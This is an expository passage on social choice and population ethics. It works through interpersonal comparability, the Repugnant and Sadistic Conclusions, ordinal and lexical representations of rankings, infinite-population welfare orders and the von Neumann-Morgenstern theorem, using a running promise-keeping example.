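If nothing about Ann's welfare is comparable with anyone else's, multiplying her levels by 10 changes nothing real, yet it reverses both verdicts. Adding 10 to her levels doesn't change her gains and losses, so it doesn't affect the total rule. But it raises her level in Help from 1 to 11, moving it from below Ben's level of 4 in Keep to above it, and leximin depends on such comparisons. The last change keeps everyone's levels in the same order, which is all leximin depends on, but it changes the sizes of the gains and losses, which matter to the total rule.

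Roemer's *Theories of Distributive Justice* restates Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem in terms of utility functions. In this form, Arrow assumes that only the order of each person's own welfare levels is meaningful. Given this assumption, independence, strong Pareto and at least three worlds, any functional that returns a ranking in every case is *dictatorial*. This means that there is one person such that whenever she is better off in one world than in another, the first ranks higher, whatever happens to everyone else. If Ann is the dictator, Keep comes first however much Ben and Cy would gain from Help.

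Measuring each person's gains and losses more finely does not help if we still cannot compare them between people. Independence lets us use only two numbers for each person, and changing the zero and unit of a person's scale can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. Ann's 1 and 9 could equally be 1 and 900, so we learn only that she prefers Keep.

Allowing comparisons between people makes other rules possible. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that if gains and losses are comparable between people but levels are not, only the total rule satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. Their argument can be followed in the promise case:

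1. Imagine a further world, (1, 8, 8), which has the same total as Keep. Anonymity lets us sort both lists, giving (4, 4, 9) for Keep and (1, 8, 8) for the new world.
2. Each person's zero is arbitrary, so we may subtract the smaller number in each place from both lists. This leaves (3, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 0).
3. Sorting and subtracting again leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which tie by anonymity. So Keep ties with (1, 8, 8).
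4. Help, at (1, 16, 16), is better than (1, 8, 8) by strong Pareto. So Help is better than Keep.

Now suppose that levels are comparable but gains and losses are not. In a conflict between two people, the worse-off person might rise from 1 to 2 while the better-off person falls from 16 to 5. Only the order of these four levels is meaningful, so the verdict must be the same for any other four levels in that order, however large the gain or the loss. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that, given separability and the earlier conditions, the ranking must always favour the worse-off person in such conflicts or always favour the better-off person. A minimal condition of equity excludes the second possibility, and leximin follows. In the promise case, changing (1, 16, 16) to (2, 5, 16) is then an improvement, as is changing (2, 5, 16) to (3, 5, 4). Keep, reordered as (4, 9, 4), is better still by strong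 Pareto, so it is better than Help.

The two arguments support opposite conclusions because they start from different assumptions about what is comparable. Both the total rule and leximin satisfy all the other conditions. This does not settle which rule is right, because we may be able to compare both levels and differences. d'Aspremont and Gevers think this is the natural assumption once we allow comparisons at all. Blackorby and Bossert report that, with at least three people, the only rules that then satisfy the same conditions are leximin and those that follow the total whenever totals differ. To choose between these, we need a moral argument about how much the worst off should count.

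The root-sum rule is missing from that result because it requires still more information. It ranks (9, 1) and (4, 4) as equal, since both have a root sum of 4. If we add 7 to every level, the lists become (16, 8) and (11, 11), with root sums of 6.83 and 6.63, so the rule now ranks the first higher. A prioritarian who uses this rule must therefore say which lives have a welfare of zero. Blackorby and Bossert show that power rules of this kind, with a suitable extension to negative levels, satisfy the conditions if ratios of welfare are meaningful.

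### Where the comparisons come from

Sen's framework shows what follows from various assumptions about comparability, but not whether any of them is true. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that people who reject the assumptions can dismiss the theorems, and people who accept them in principle may still be unable to apply them to real people. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, says that work in this tradition, including much of his own, left it unclear what personal utility is or what comparing it between people means. He instead follows John Harsanyi in deriving a sum of utilities from decisions under risk.

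*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), another preprint, tries to justify the comparison of differences instead of assuming it. It considers only sets of utility functions that satisfy its own definition of comparability, and proves that the classical derivation of the total rule still works for them. This justifies the comparison only if the definition captures what we mean by saying that one person gains more than another.

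Pivato suggests that rough comparisons of people's welfare may be enough. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp, few would dispute that Zara is better off. People also seem able to compare their own welfare at different ages, even though their personality and tastes may have changed greatly, which suggests that psychological differences do not rule out all comparison.

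Rough comparisons give an incomplete ranking. Suppose one unit on Ann's scale is worth *k* units on Ben's and Cy's, and we know only that *k* lies within some range. Moving from Keep to Help lowers Ann's welfare by 8*k* and raises Ben's and Cy's by a combined 24, so Help has the greater total if *k* is below 3. If we are sure that *k* lies between 1 and 2, Help is better. If *k* could be anywhere from 1 to 4, we cannot rank the two, although both are still better than Neither. The ranking may be incomplete because we don't know the true *k* or because there is no true *k*. Pivato's model allows both interpretations.

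### Worlds with different numbers of people

So far, the worlds being compared have contained the same people. But many actions affect who will exist, and then ranking worlds by total welfare can give a different result from ranking them by average welfare. Suppose a version of Keep has a fourth person, Dee, with a welfare of 2. Adding her raises the total from 17 to 19 but lowers the average from 5.67 to 4.75.

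A *critical-level* rule adds up the amounts by which people's welfare exceeds some fixed level *c*:

Σ (w − c).

Adding Dee improves things if *c* is 1 and makes them worse if *c* is 3. The total rule is the special case in which *c* is zero. Hammond builds the choice of *c* into the scale by assigning zero welfare to a life whose addition to the population is neither desirable nor undesirable, but we must still decide which lives those are.

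Each of these rules has unwelcome implications, which Sakamoto (2025) illustrates with small numbers in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*. Ten people with welfare 10 have a total of 100, while 101 people with welfare 1 have a total of 101. The total rule therefore ranks the larger population higher, even if a life at 1 is barely worth living. However good the lives in the smaller population are, a large enough population of lives barely worth living ranks above it. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*.

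The average rule avoids this, since the averages are 10 and 1. But suppose we must add either one person at −1 or a hundred people at 1 to the ten people at 10. The average would be 9 with the one person and about 1.8 with the hundred, so the average rule favors adding the one life that is not worth living, a result called the *Sadistic Conclusion*. A critical level of 2 gives the same result, because adding the person at −1 lowers the sum by 3 and adding the hundred people at 1 lowers it by 100.

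The average rule's advantage over the total also depends on who else exists. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that the average rule ranks adding many poor lives above adding fewer good ones when the background population is large enough and its average welfare is zero or less. For example, if 10,000 people have welfare zero, adding ten people at 10 raises the average to about 0.010, while adding 200 people at 1 raises it to about 0.020.

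### An impossibility theorem

It is natural to hope that some cleverer rule avoids both conclusions. Sakamoto proves that no transitive ranking of finite populations satisfies all six of these conditions:

- *No Sadistic Conclusion*: adding any number of people with positive welfare to a population is at least as good as adding any number with negative welfare.
- *No Repugnant Conclusion*: for some population of people with positive welfare and some positive level ε, that population is at least as good as any number of people at ε.
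- *Minimal equity*: dividing a population's total welfare equally among its members never makes things worse.
- *Minimal increase*: if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with the higher level is better.
- *Extended continuity*: if every list in a series is at least as good as some fixed list, and the series approaches a limit, the limit is at least as good too. The same holds for "at most as good as", and for lists of different lengths.
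- *Compensation for a life at zero*: given any population of people with positive welfare, there is some population of the same people, none of them worse off and all still with positive welfare, that is at least as good as the original even with one person at zero added.

To see why, suppose ten people are at welfare level 10. By the last condition, some improvement in their lives makes up for adding one person at zero. Say raising them all to 20 is enough. The ban on the Sadistic Conclusion means that adding one person just above zero is at least as good as adding a million just below it, and that adding a million just above zero is at least as good as adding one just below it. By continuity, adding one person at zero is as good as adding a million at zero. So ten people at 20 and a million at zero are at least as good as the original ten. Dividing the total of 200 equally does not make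 things worse and gives everyone just under 0.0002. Raising everyone to 0.001 is an improvement. Therefore 1,000,010 people at 0.001 are better than ten people at 10, and the same reasoning works for any starting population and any positive level.

Sakamoto's paper is a preprint, but the proof is short enough to check by hand. He would give up the last condition, and describes a rule that satisfies the other conditions as well as anonymity and strong Pareto. The rule's drawback is that adding a single life at zero to some very happy populations makes things worse, and no further gain to the other people can make up for it. One could instead give up continuity, as in leximin, or accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

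*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) makes it harder to escape the impossibility result by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Its theorem does not require continuity, allows gaps in the ranking, and replaces the ban on that conclusion with a weaker condition. The condition is roughly that, for any existing population, adding some number of excellent lives must be at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. The total rule violates even this condition, because enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any amount of suffering.

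Arrhenius's other conditions are also mild. One is that a slight gain to one person does not outweigh very large gains to enough others. But the exact version of the theorem assumes that only finitely many welfare levels lie between any two. Arrhenius replies that if welfare varies continuously, we can pick out a finely spaced set of levels and apply the theorem to those. Someone who gives excellent lives lexical priority over barely good ones can still resist by denying that any finite series of slight losses leads from an excellent life to a barely good one.

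## When can a ranking of worlds be written as numbers?

Some of the rankings so far came with numbers attached, such as total welfare. A theorist can also start from the ranking alone and look for numbers that match it. A function u that gives every world a real number *represents* a ranking if, for all worlds w and v,

u(w) ≥ u(v) if and only if w ≽ v.

Economists call u an *ordinal* utility function because only the order of its values matters. The function does not yet account for risk, since it compares worlds that are certain to come about.

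A function that assigns 3 to Keep, 2 to Help and 1 to Neither represents the promise-first ranking. No single function can represent an incomplete ranking, because for any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. The cautious person who leaves Keep and Help unranked would need two functions, one for each ranking that attracts her.

### Countably many worlds

A set is countable if we can list its members as first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends. Every complete preorder on a countable set of worlds has an ordinal representation. To build one, list the worlds in any order as w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and define

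u(w) = Σ 2^(−n), summing over every n for which w ≻ wₙ.

A world thus collects ½ if it is better than the first world on the list, ¼ if it is better than the second, and so on. The sum never exceeds 1, however long the list. The proof that u represents the ranking has three steps:

1. Suppose w ≽ v. By transitivity, every world that is worse than v is also worse than w. The sum for w therefore includes every term in the sum for v, so u(w) ≥ u(v).
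2. Suppose w ≻ v, and let v be number k on the list. The sum for w includes 2^(−k), but the sum for v does not, because no world is better than itself. So u(w) > u(v).
3. Suppose w ≽ v is false. By completeness v ≻ w, so u(v) > u(w) by step 2. Hence u(w) ≥ u(v) holds only when w ≽ v.

If we list the three worlds in the order Keep, Help, Neither, the numbers for the promise-first ranking are ⅜ for Keep, ⅛ for Help and 0 for Neither. If we list them in the order Neither, Help, Keep, the numbers are ¾ for Keep, ½ for Help and 0 for Neither. The gap between Keep and Help is twice the gap between Help and Neither in the first set, but half of it in the second. The ranking is the same in both cases, so we can't learn anything about it by comparing the gaps.

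More generally, if u represents a ranking, so does any strictly increasing transformation of u, meaning any change that keeps the numbers in the same order. Total welfare is 16 higher in Help than in Keep, and 8 higher in Keep than in Neither. The conclusion that the first improvement is twice as great as the second depends on the welfare scale, not on the order of the worlds.

### Debreu's theorem

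If welfare varies continuously, there are too many worlds to list. The economist Gerard Debreu dealt with such cases in 1954. A complete preorder on any set of worlds has a real-valued representation if and only if there is a countable set Z of worlds such that, whenever w ≻ v, some z in Z satisfies w ≽ z ≽ v.

The members of Z serve as markers. When we rank three people's welfare levels by their total, the markers can be the worlds in which every level is a rational number, because some such world has a total between any two different totals. To represent the ranking, we number the markers and give each world a score, adding 2^(−n) for each marker n that the world is better than and another 2^(−n) for each marker n that it is at least as good as. Suppose w ≻ v, with a marker between them. Either w is better than the marker and v is not, or w ties with the marker and v is worse than it. In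 both cases, w's score includes a term that v's does not.

Conversely, the markers can be built from any representation u. For each interval between two fractions, choose one world whose value lies in it, if there is one. Then add one world from the upper edge of each gap in the values of u. There are only countably many gaps, because each contains a fraction that no other gap contains.

In a better-known version of the theorem, worlds are finite lists of welfare levels, and every continuous complete preorder of them can be represented by a continuous function. Continuity is not necessary for a representation, however. Suppose we rank worlds by how many people have a welfare of at least 10. This ranking is not continuous, because a tiny gain in one person's welfare can lift a world above many others, but the number of people at or above 10 still represents it.

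### Why some lexical rankings have no numbers

Suppose each world has two features, x and y, each measured by a real number from 0 to 1. A lexical ranking puts (x, y) above (x′, y′) if x is greater than x′, or if x equals x′ and y is greater than y′. This is a complete preorder, but no real-valued function represents it. To see why, suppose that some function u did:

1. For each value of x, the world (x, 1) is better than (x, 0). So there is an interval of numbers between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1).
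2. If x′ is greater than x, then (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1). The whole interval for x′ therefore lies above the interval for x, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, and different intervals contain different fractions.
4. There are uncountably many values of x but only countably many fractions. So u cannot exist.

The proof uses only two values of y. The problem arises because x varies continuously and y still matters at every value of x. The promise-first ranking can be written as numbers because the agent either keeps her promise or breaks it. If t is total welfare, the function t/(1 + |t|) maps every total to a number between −1 and 1 without changing the order, and we can add 2 if the agent keeps her promise. Keep then gets 2.94, Help 0.97 and Neither 0.90, and no gain to Ben and Cy could bring Help up to 1. If there are many promises, subtracting 2 for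 each broken one works the same way.

If the priorities are reversed, so that total welfare comes first and the promise only breaks ties, the ranking gives the promise much less weight. Yet it has no real-valued representation if the total can be any real number. Leximin also has none when at least two people's welfare can vary continuously. So whether a moral view has a numerical representation is a poor guide to how absolute its priorities are. Whether a representation exists also depends on how finely welfare varies. If welfare comes only in small fixed steps, a finite population has only countably many possible lists of welfare levels, and every complete preorder of them has a representation.

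The lack of a representation is not an objection to a moral view. A lexical ranking is still complete and transitive, and it identifies a best world, or several tied for best, in any finite set of worlds. We can also write it by giving each world a vector (x, y), an ordered list of numbers, and comparing the vectors lexically. For leximin, the vector lists people's welfare levels from worst off to best off. How such views should deal with risk is a harder question.

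### Infinitely many people

The total rule fails for a different reason when a world contains infinitely many people or generations. The total is infinite whether everyone has a welfare of 1 or everyone has a welfare of 2. Strong Pareto gives the obvious answer that the second world is better, but it conflicts with anonymity if anonymity lets us rearrange infinitely many people's welfare levels at once.

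Suppose people stand in a line, one for each integer. In world A, persons 1, 2, 3 and so on have a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0. World B is the same except that person 0 also has 1. B is better by strong Pareto. But moving every welfare level one place down the line turns A into B, so the two worlds are equally good by anonymity.

Most economists who work on this problem retreat to *finite anonymity*, which allows only rearrangements that involve finitely many people. It is consistent with strong Pareto. But Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function satisfies both conditions, and according to *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020), two possible welfare levels are enough for the impossibility. It can be derived in much the same way as the lexical result. Number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, let each have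 a welfare of 0 or 1, and suppose that a function W satisfies both conditions:

1. List all the fractions as r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. For each real number p, let x(p) be the world in which person n has 1 if rₙ is less than p, and 0 otherwise.
2. Let y(p) be the same world with one further person raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, W(y(p)) is greater than W(x(p)), so there is an interval between them.
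3. Take any q greater than p. Everyone who has 1 in x(p) also has 1 in x(q), and so do infinitely many others, because infinitely many fractions lie between p and q.
4. So x(q) is better than y(p). If the further person in y(p) has 0 in x(q), finite anonymity lets us first swap her level with that of someone who has 1 only in x(q), and strong Pareto then applies.
5. The intervals for different values of p therefore never overlap. There is one for each real number, and each contains a fraction, which is impossible.

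Weakening Pareto can make a numerical ranking possible. *Weak Pareto* applies only when everyone is better off in one world than in another, and it requires that world to rank higher. If welfare levels are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the welfare of the worst-off person is a function that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity. Basu and Mitra showed that no function satisfies both if welfare can take any value from 0 to 1. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, strengthen weak Pareto slightly, so that a world also ranks higher if nobody is worse off in it and all but finitely many people are better off. They prove that a function satisfying this condition and finite anonymity exists if and only if the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, negative as well as positive.

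Their rule for levels 1, 2, 3 and so on first compares the number of people at level 1 and ranks the world with fewer as better. If the counts are equal, it moves to the next level, but it stops at the first level with infinitely many people. This lexical ranking has infinitely many stages, but it can still be represented by real numbers, because each stage compares only whole numbers or infinity and a countable set of markers is enough. The drawback is that it doesn't count anyone above the level where it stops. If every second person is at level 1, for example, it makes no difference whether the others are at level 5 or level 9.

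Another solution is to give up anonymity and discount the future. If each year's welfare counts for 1 percent less than the previous year's, bounded welfare levels have a finite sum, and ranking worlds by this sum satisfies strong Pareto. But a unit of welfare a century from now counts for only 0.37 times as much as a unit today. In 1928, the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible."

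### A complete ranking that nobody can describe

A ranking can exist without a real-valued representation, as the lexical case shows. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete preorder of infinite worlds satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. He starts with the partial ranking that the two conditions require, in which one world is better than another if, after a rearrangement of finitely many people's levels, nobody is worse off in it and somebody is better off. This leaves many pairs unranked, but by a theorem of Edward Szpilrajn, any such partial ranking can be extended to a complete one that keeps all its comparisons.

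The proof of Szpilrajn's theorem depends on the axiom of choice, according to which any collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for picking. So Svensson's argument proves that a complete ranking exists but doesn't show how it ranks the remaining pairs.

In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) shows that this dependence on the axiom of choice is unavoidable. If welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, a complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and even just weak Pareto yields a non-measurable set, one so irregular that it has no well-defined size. Some models of set theory satisfy the usual axioms and a weaker choice axiom that suffices for most of economics, but contain no such sets, so the ranking does not exist in them. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a complete ranking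 by a formula of set theory and prove that it meets the two conditions.

Zame also claimed that any such ranking must treat almost all pairs of worlds as ties. Greinecker and Nielsen refute this in a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* They make a small change to Svensson's construction and get a ranking with almost no ties. They also confirm Zame's other theorems.

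*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2009) reaches a similar conclusion for worlds in which everyone has 0 or 1. Lauwers assumes finite anonymity and a version of Pareto that applies when infinitely many people gain. He uses each infinite set S of positive whole numbers n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … to define two worlds. In the first, people n₁ through n₂ − 1 have 1, as do people n₃ through n₄ − 1, and so on. In the second, the people in the blocks between these have 1. Everyone else in each world has 0. He colors S red if the second world is better and blue if it is not.

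Lauwers shows that we can always change the color by deleting numbers from S. If S is red, deleting n₁ makes the two worlds trade places, except that the people from n₁ up to n₂ now have 0 in both. The world that was worse is still worse, but it now comes second, so the new set is blue. If S is blue, we can delete other numbers to get a red set. So every infinite set of numbers has infinite subsets of both colors. Mathematicians call such a coloring a *non-Ramsey set*, and nobody can prove that one exists without some form of the axiom of choice. According to Lauwers, we know that the complete ranking exists and that nobody will ever find it.

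An agent cannot use a ranking that nobody can describe. If she accepts finite anonymity and strong Pareto, any ranking she can use must leave some infinite worlds unranked relative to each other.

### Partial rankings of infinite worlds

The comparisons Svensson starts with are explicit but few. For example, they do not rank a world above the original if the only changes are that one person loses 1 and another gains 100. The *overtaking* criterion makes more comparisons. It goes through the people in order and keeps a running total of their welfare in the first world minus their welfare in the second. If the total eventually stays above some positive number, the first world is better. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that overtaking has no real-valued representation either.

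A more serious problem is that overtaking depends on the order in which we list people. Let the welfare levels be 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on in one world, and 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on in another. As we add up welfare along the list, the first world leads by 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, so it is better. But infinitely many people are better off in each world than in the other. If we start the list with two people who are better off in the second world, and then alternate between the two groups, the second world comes out better, although nobody's welfare has changed. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, object that a person's place in time should not matter to an impartial ranking, and that infinitely many people living at once would have no natural order.

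They propose *permutation invariance* instead. If we rearrange people's welfare levels in the same way in both worlds, the comparison between the worlds must stay the same. This condition is weaker than full anonymity and consistent with strong Pareto, but the philosopher Amanda Askell showed in 2018 that permutation invariance and strong Pareto together rule out completeness. Suppose that an infinite group has 1 in world w, a separate infinite group has 1 in world v, and everyone else has 0. Exchanging the levels of the two groups turns each world into the other, so neither can be better, and if they are comparable they must tie. Now lower one member of the first group to 0 in w and call the result w⁻. Infinitely many members of that group still have 1, so by the same argument v and w⁻ must tie if they are comparable. But w is better than w⁻ by strong Pareto, so v cannot tie with both and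 must be incomparable with at least one of them.

Goodman and Lederman then ask how much a ranking can still compare. They consider worlds in which people's welfare takes only finitely many values, though infinitely many people may share each value. Under their ranking, if only finitely many people's welfare differs between two such worlds, the world with the greater total welfare among those people is better. If infinitely many people are better off in one world and only finitely many are worse off, that world is better. If infinitely many people are better off in each world than in the other, the worlds are incomparable.

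Goodman and Lederman prove that no ranking can compare more pairs than this one if it satisfies strong Pareto, permutation invariance and a third condition. The third condition is that if w is at least as good as v, it remains so when we average each person's level in both worlds with her level in some third world. They acknowledge that this rules out some forms of egalitarianism. It also rules out the root-sum rule, which ranks (9, 1) and (4, 4) equally but favors the unequal world once we average both with (14, 14). Even someone who accepts all three conditions may find the result hard to accept. If infinitely many people are better off by 100 in one world than in another, and infinitely many others are worse off by 1, the ranking does not compare the two worlds, even if 999 people gain for every one who loses in each generation.

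Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, keeps the order of the people and represents total welfare with *hyperreal* numbers. These extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones, and we can define each by an infinite sequence of real numbers. If everyone has a welfare of 1, the running totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and this sequence defines the infinite number Ord calls ω. If everyone has 2, the value is 2ω, and raising one person's welfare by 7 adds exactly 7. Rearranging finitely many people doesn't change the value, because the running totals are the same from some point on. These values therefore satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, which no real-valued function can do.

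But two sequences can define the same hyperreal number even if they differ at infinitely many positions. An *ultrafilter* determines which differences count. Suppose the differences in welfare between two worlds are 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, so the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, positive at odd positions and negative at even ones. The first world ranks higher under an ultrafilter where the even positions don't count, and lower under one where the odd positions don't count. Choosing a single ultrafilter would give a complete ranking, but nobody can fully specify one. Ord instead accepts a comparison as determinately true only if it holds for every ultrafilter, which leaves this pair unranked.

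## What does the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem add to a moral ranking?

An ordinal utility function shows which of two worlds is better, but not whether a gamble between a very good world and a bad one is better than the certainty of something in between. An agent who sets out to help Ben and Cy but may arrive too late faces such a gamble. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, if a ranking of prospects satisfies four axioms, we can give each world a number so that one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its expected number is at least as high. The proof works for any relation that satisfies the axioms, whether it is somebody's preference or betterness.

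### The four axioms

Let L and M be prospects over a finite set of worlds, and let α be a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The *mixture* αL + (1 − α)M gives each world α times its probability under L plus 1 − α times its probability under M. For example, if L is an even chance of Help or Neither and M is Keep for certain, mixing them equally gives Keep a probability of ½ and Help and Neither ¼ each. A prospect is only a list of final probabilities, so it makes no difference whether the agent tosses two coins in a row or draws once from a hat.

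McCarthy, in *Probability in Ethics*, states the axioms in essentially this form:

- *Completeness*: L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity*: if L ≻ M and M ≻ N, there are probabilities α and β, strictly between 0 and 1, such that αL + (1 − α)N ≻ M and M ≻ βL + (1 − β)N.
- *Independence*: L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N.

Completeness is more demanding for prospects than for worlds. Someone can be sure that Help is better than Keep and Keep better than Neither, yet have no idea whether a 37 percent chance of Help and a 63 percent chance of Neither is better than Keep.

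Continuity means that no prospect is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. In McCarthy's example, if you prefer $1,000 to $100 and $100 to $10, you should prefer some gamble between $1,000 and $10 to a certain $100. The gamble might have a one in a billion chance of paying $10 and otherwise pay $1,000. Moral views that give one consideration lexical priority can violate this axiom.

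Independence means that adding the same chance of the same thing to both sides of a comparison does not change their ranking. Suppose a storm may keep the agent at home, so that the outcome is Neither whatever she planned. Planning to keep the promise is then better than planning to help Ben and Cy if and only if keeping the promise would be better than helping them in fine weather.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never listed independence among their axioms, and its absence confused readers for years. According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed it without saying so. They applied mixing to whole classes of equally preferred prospects rather than to individual prospects. This makes sense only if replacing a prospect in a mixture with an equally preferred one never changes how good the mixture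 is, which is a version of independence. Norman Dalkey noticed this in 1949, but few people read him. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of independence in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952.

### The theorem and its proof

Write L(w) for the probability that prospect L gives to world w. A ranking of prospects satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u that gives each world a real number such that, for all L and M,

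L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(w) · u(w) ≥ Σ M(w) · u(w).

Any such u is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. It is easy to check that a ranking by expected value satisfies the axioms. The harder part is to construct u from the ranking:

1. *Choose a best and a worst world.* There are finitely many worlds and the ranking is complete and transitive, so some world B is at least as good as all the others and some world Z is at least as bad. If B and Z tie, independence implies that all prospects tie, and we can give every world the same number. So suppose that B is better than Z. Let G(p) be the gamble that gives B with probability p and Z otherwise.
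2. *A higher chance of the best world is better.* If p is greater than 0, G(p) is better than Z. This is obvious when p is 1, and otherwise it follows from independence, because G(p) is what we get from Z by replacing a chance p of Z with the same chance of B. Now let q be less than p. We can turn G(p) into G(q) by replacing part of it with Z, so by independence G(p) is better than G(q).
3. *Match each world with a gamble.* Take a world w that is worse than B and better than Z. As p rises from 0 to 1, G(p) goes from worse than w to better than w. Let p* be the point where this changes. If G(p*) were better than w, then by continuity we could mix in a little of Z and still have something better than w. That mixture would be a gamble G(p) with p below p*, where the gambles are supposed to be worse than w. If G(p*) were worse than w, we could mix in a little of B and reach a similar contradiction.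 By completeness, w and G(p*) tie. Step 2 ensures that no other gamble between B and Z ties with w. Define u(w) as p*, u(B) as 1 and u(Z) as 0. Any world that ties with B or Z gets the same number as it does.
4. *Substitute.* Take any prospect L. By independence, we can replace each world w in it with the gamble G(u(w)) without making L better or worse. We do this for one world at a time. What remains is a gamble between B and Z alone, in which the probability of B is Σ L(w) · u(w).
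5. *Compare.* Every prospect thus ties with a gamble between B and Z. By step 2, the better of two such gambles is the one with the higher chance of B. So L ≽ M if and only if the expected utility of L is at least as great as that of M.

A world's utility is therefore the probability p at which a gamble with chance p of the best world and chance 1 − p of the worst is exactly as good as that world.

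Other functions represent the same ranking, but they differ from u only in their zero and unit. If v = au + b for some positive a and any b, the expected value of v is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so v ranks prospects in the same order. Conversely, suppose the expected value of some function v also represents the ranking. Since w ties with G(u(w)), v must give them the same expected value:

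v(w) = u(w) · v(B) + (1 − u(w)) · v(Z) = (v(B) − v(Z)) · u(w) + v(Z).

So v = au + b, where a = v(B) − v(Z), which is positive because B is better than Z. McCarthy compares this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Changing the scale can change every number, but a utility difference that is twice as large as another on one scale is twice as large on every scale. With ordinal functions for the same ranking, the larger of two differences under one function can be the smaller under another.

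### Calibrating the promise

Suppose we rank prospects by expected total welfare, and total welfare is 33 in Help, 17 in Keep and 9 in Neither. As we saw in the first section, a gamble between Help and Neither ties with Keep when Help has a probability of ⅓, so Keep has a utility of ⅓ on a scale from 0 (Neither) to 1 (Help). We can now compare other prospects without using the welfare figures. Take a prospect that gives Keep a probability of ½ and Help and Neither ¼ each. If we replace Keep with the gamble that ties with it, the total probability of Help is ½ · ⅓ + ¼ = 5/12. This is more than ⅓, so the prospect is better than Keep for certain. The expected totals, 19 for the prospect and 17 for Keep, give the same ranking.

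Other rankings of prospects give Keep a different utility, even if they put the three worlds in the same order.

| Basis for ranking prospects | Neither | Keep | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total welfare | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Expected sum of square roots | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Expected value, with Help worth only 18 | 0 | 8/9 | 1 |

Someone who uses the second row would help Ben and Cy only if the chance of reaching them in time were above one half, while someone who uses the first row would help at any chance above one third. If a person thinks Keep is the best world, we instead ask her how likely Keep would have to be, in a gamble between Keep and Neither, for the gamble to be as good as Help. If she answers one in ten, Help has a utility of 0.1, and if she answers one in a thousand, 0.001. If she says that any chance of keeping the promise is better than Help for certain, her ranking violates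 continuity and we cannot assign Help a utility.

### The ranking of prospects comes first

McCarthy thinks it is a serious mistake to read the theorem as a method for extending a ranking of worlds to risky choices. He finds this idea in the philosophers Derek Parfit and Samuel Scheffler, who begin with an ordering of worlds from better to worse and add that the best prospect is the one with the greatest expected goodness. His objection is that expected goodness requires a measure of how good each world is, which an ordering does not provide. He considers three ways to provide this measure.

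We could accept every function that represents the order of the worlds, and call one prospect at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high on all of them. Some functions that put Help at 1 and Neither at 0 put Keep at 0.9, and others put it at 0.1. Keep is better than an even chance of Help or Neither if it is at 0.9 and worse if it is at 0.1, so the two prospects are unranked. Almost all other pairs are unranked too.

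We could instead pick a function that looks natural, such as one that makes every step in the ranking equally large. This old proposal would put Keep at ½. McCarthy objects that it is arbitrary, and asks us to imagine a connoisseur who can distinguish a vast number of wines. If all steps are equal, a 50-50 gamble between the best wine and a rough house wine is as good for her as a 50-50 gamble between the second-best wine and a slightly better house wine. But she may think that the best wine is much better than the second-best, while one house wine is barely better than the other.

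Finally, we could assume that betterness satisfies the axioms and define goodness as the function that the theorem provides. The claim about expected goodness is then true, but it doesn't help us rank prospects, because we need to know their ranking before we can find the function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had more or less defined utility as the thing whose expected value we may legitimately calculate. This definition leaves open whether the function also measures how good a world is in some independent sense.

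The theorem still greatly reduces the number of judgments a person has to make. If there are a hundred worlds, someone who accepts the axioms needs only 98 judgments, one for each world between the best and the worst, to rank infinitely many prospects. The theorem can also expose inconsistency. A person who thinks that Keep ties with a one-third chance of Help, and also prefers Keep to an even chance of Help, must give up one of these judgments or an axiom.

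But a consistent ranking can still be morally wrong. If we reverse the ranking in the first row of the table, so that Neither has a utility of 1, Keep ⅔ and Help 0, the new ranking also satisfies all four axioms. Yet it ranks highest whatever is worst for Ann, Ben and Cy taken together.

### Why should betterness obey the axioms?

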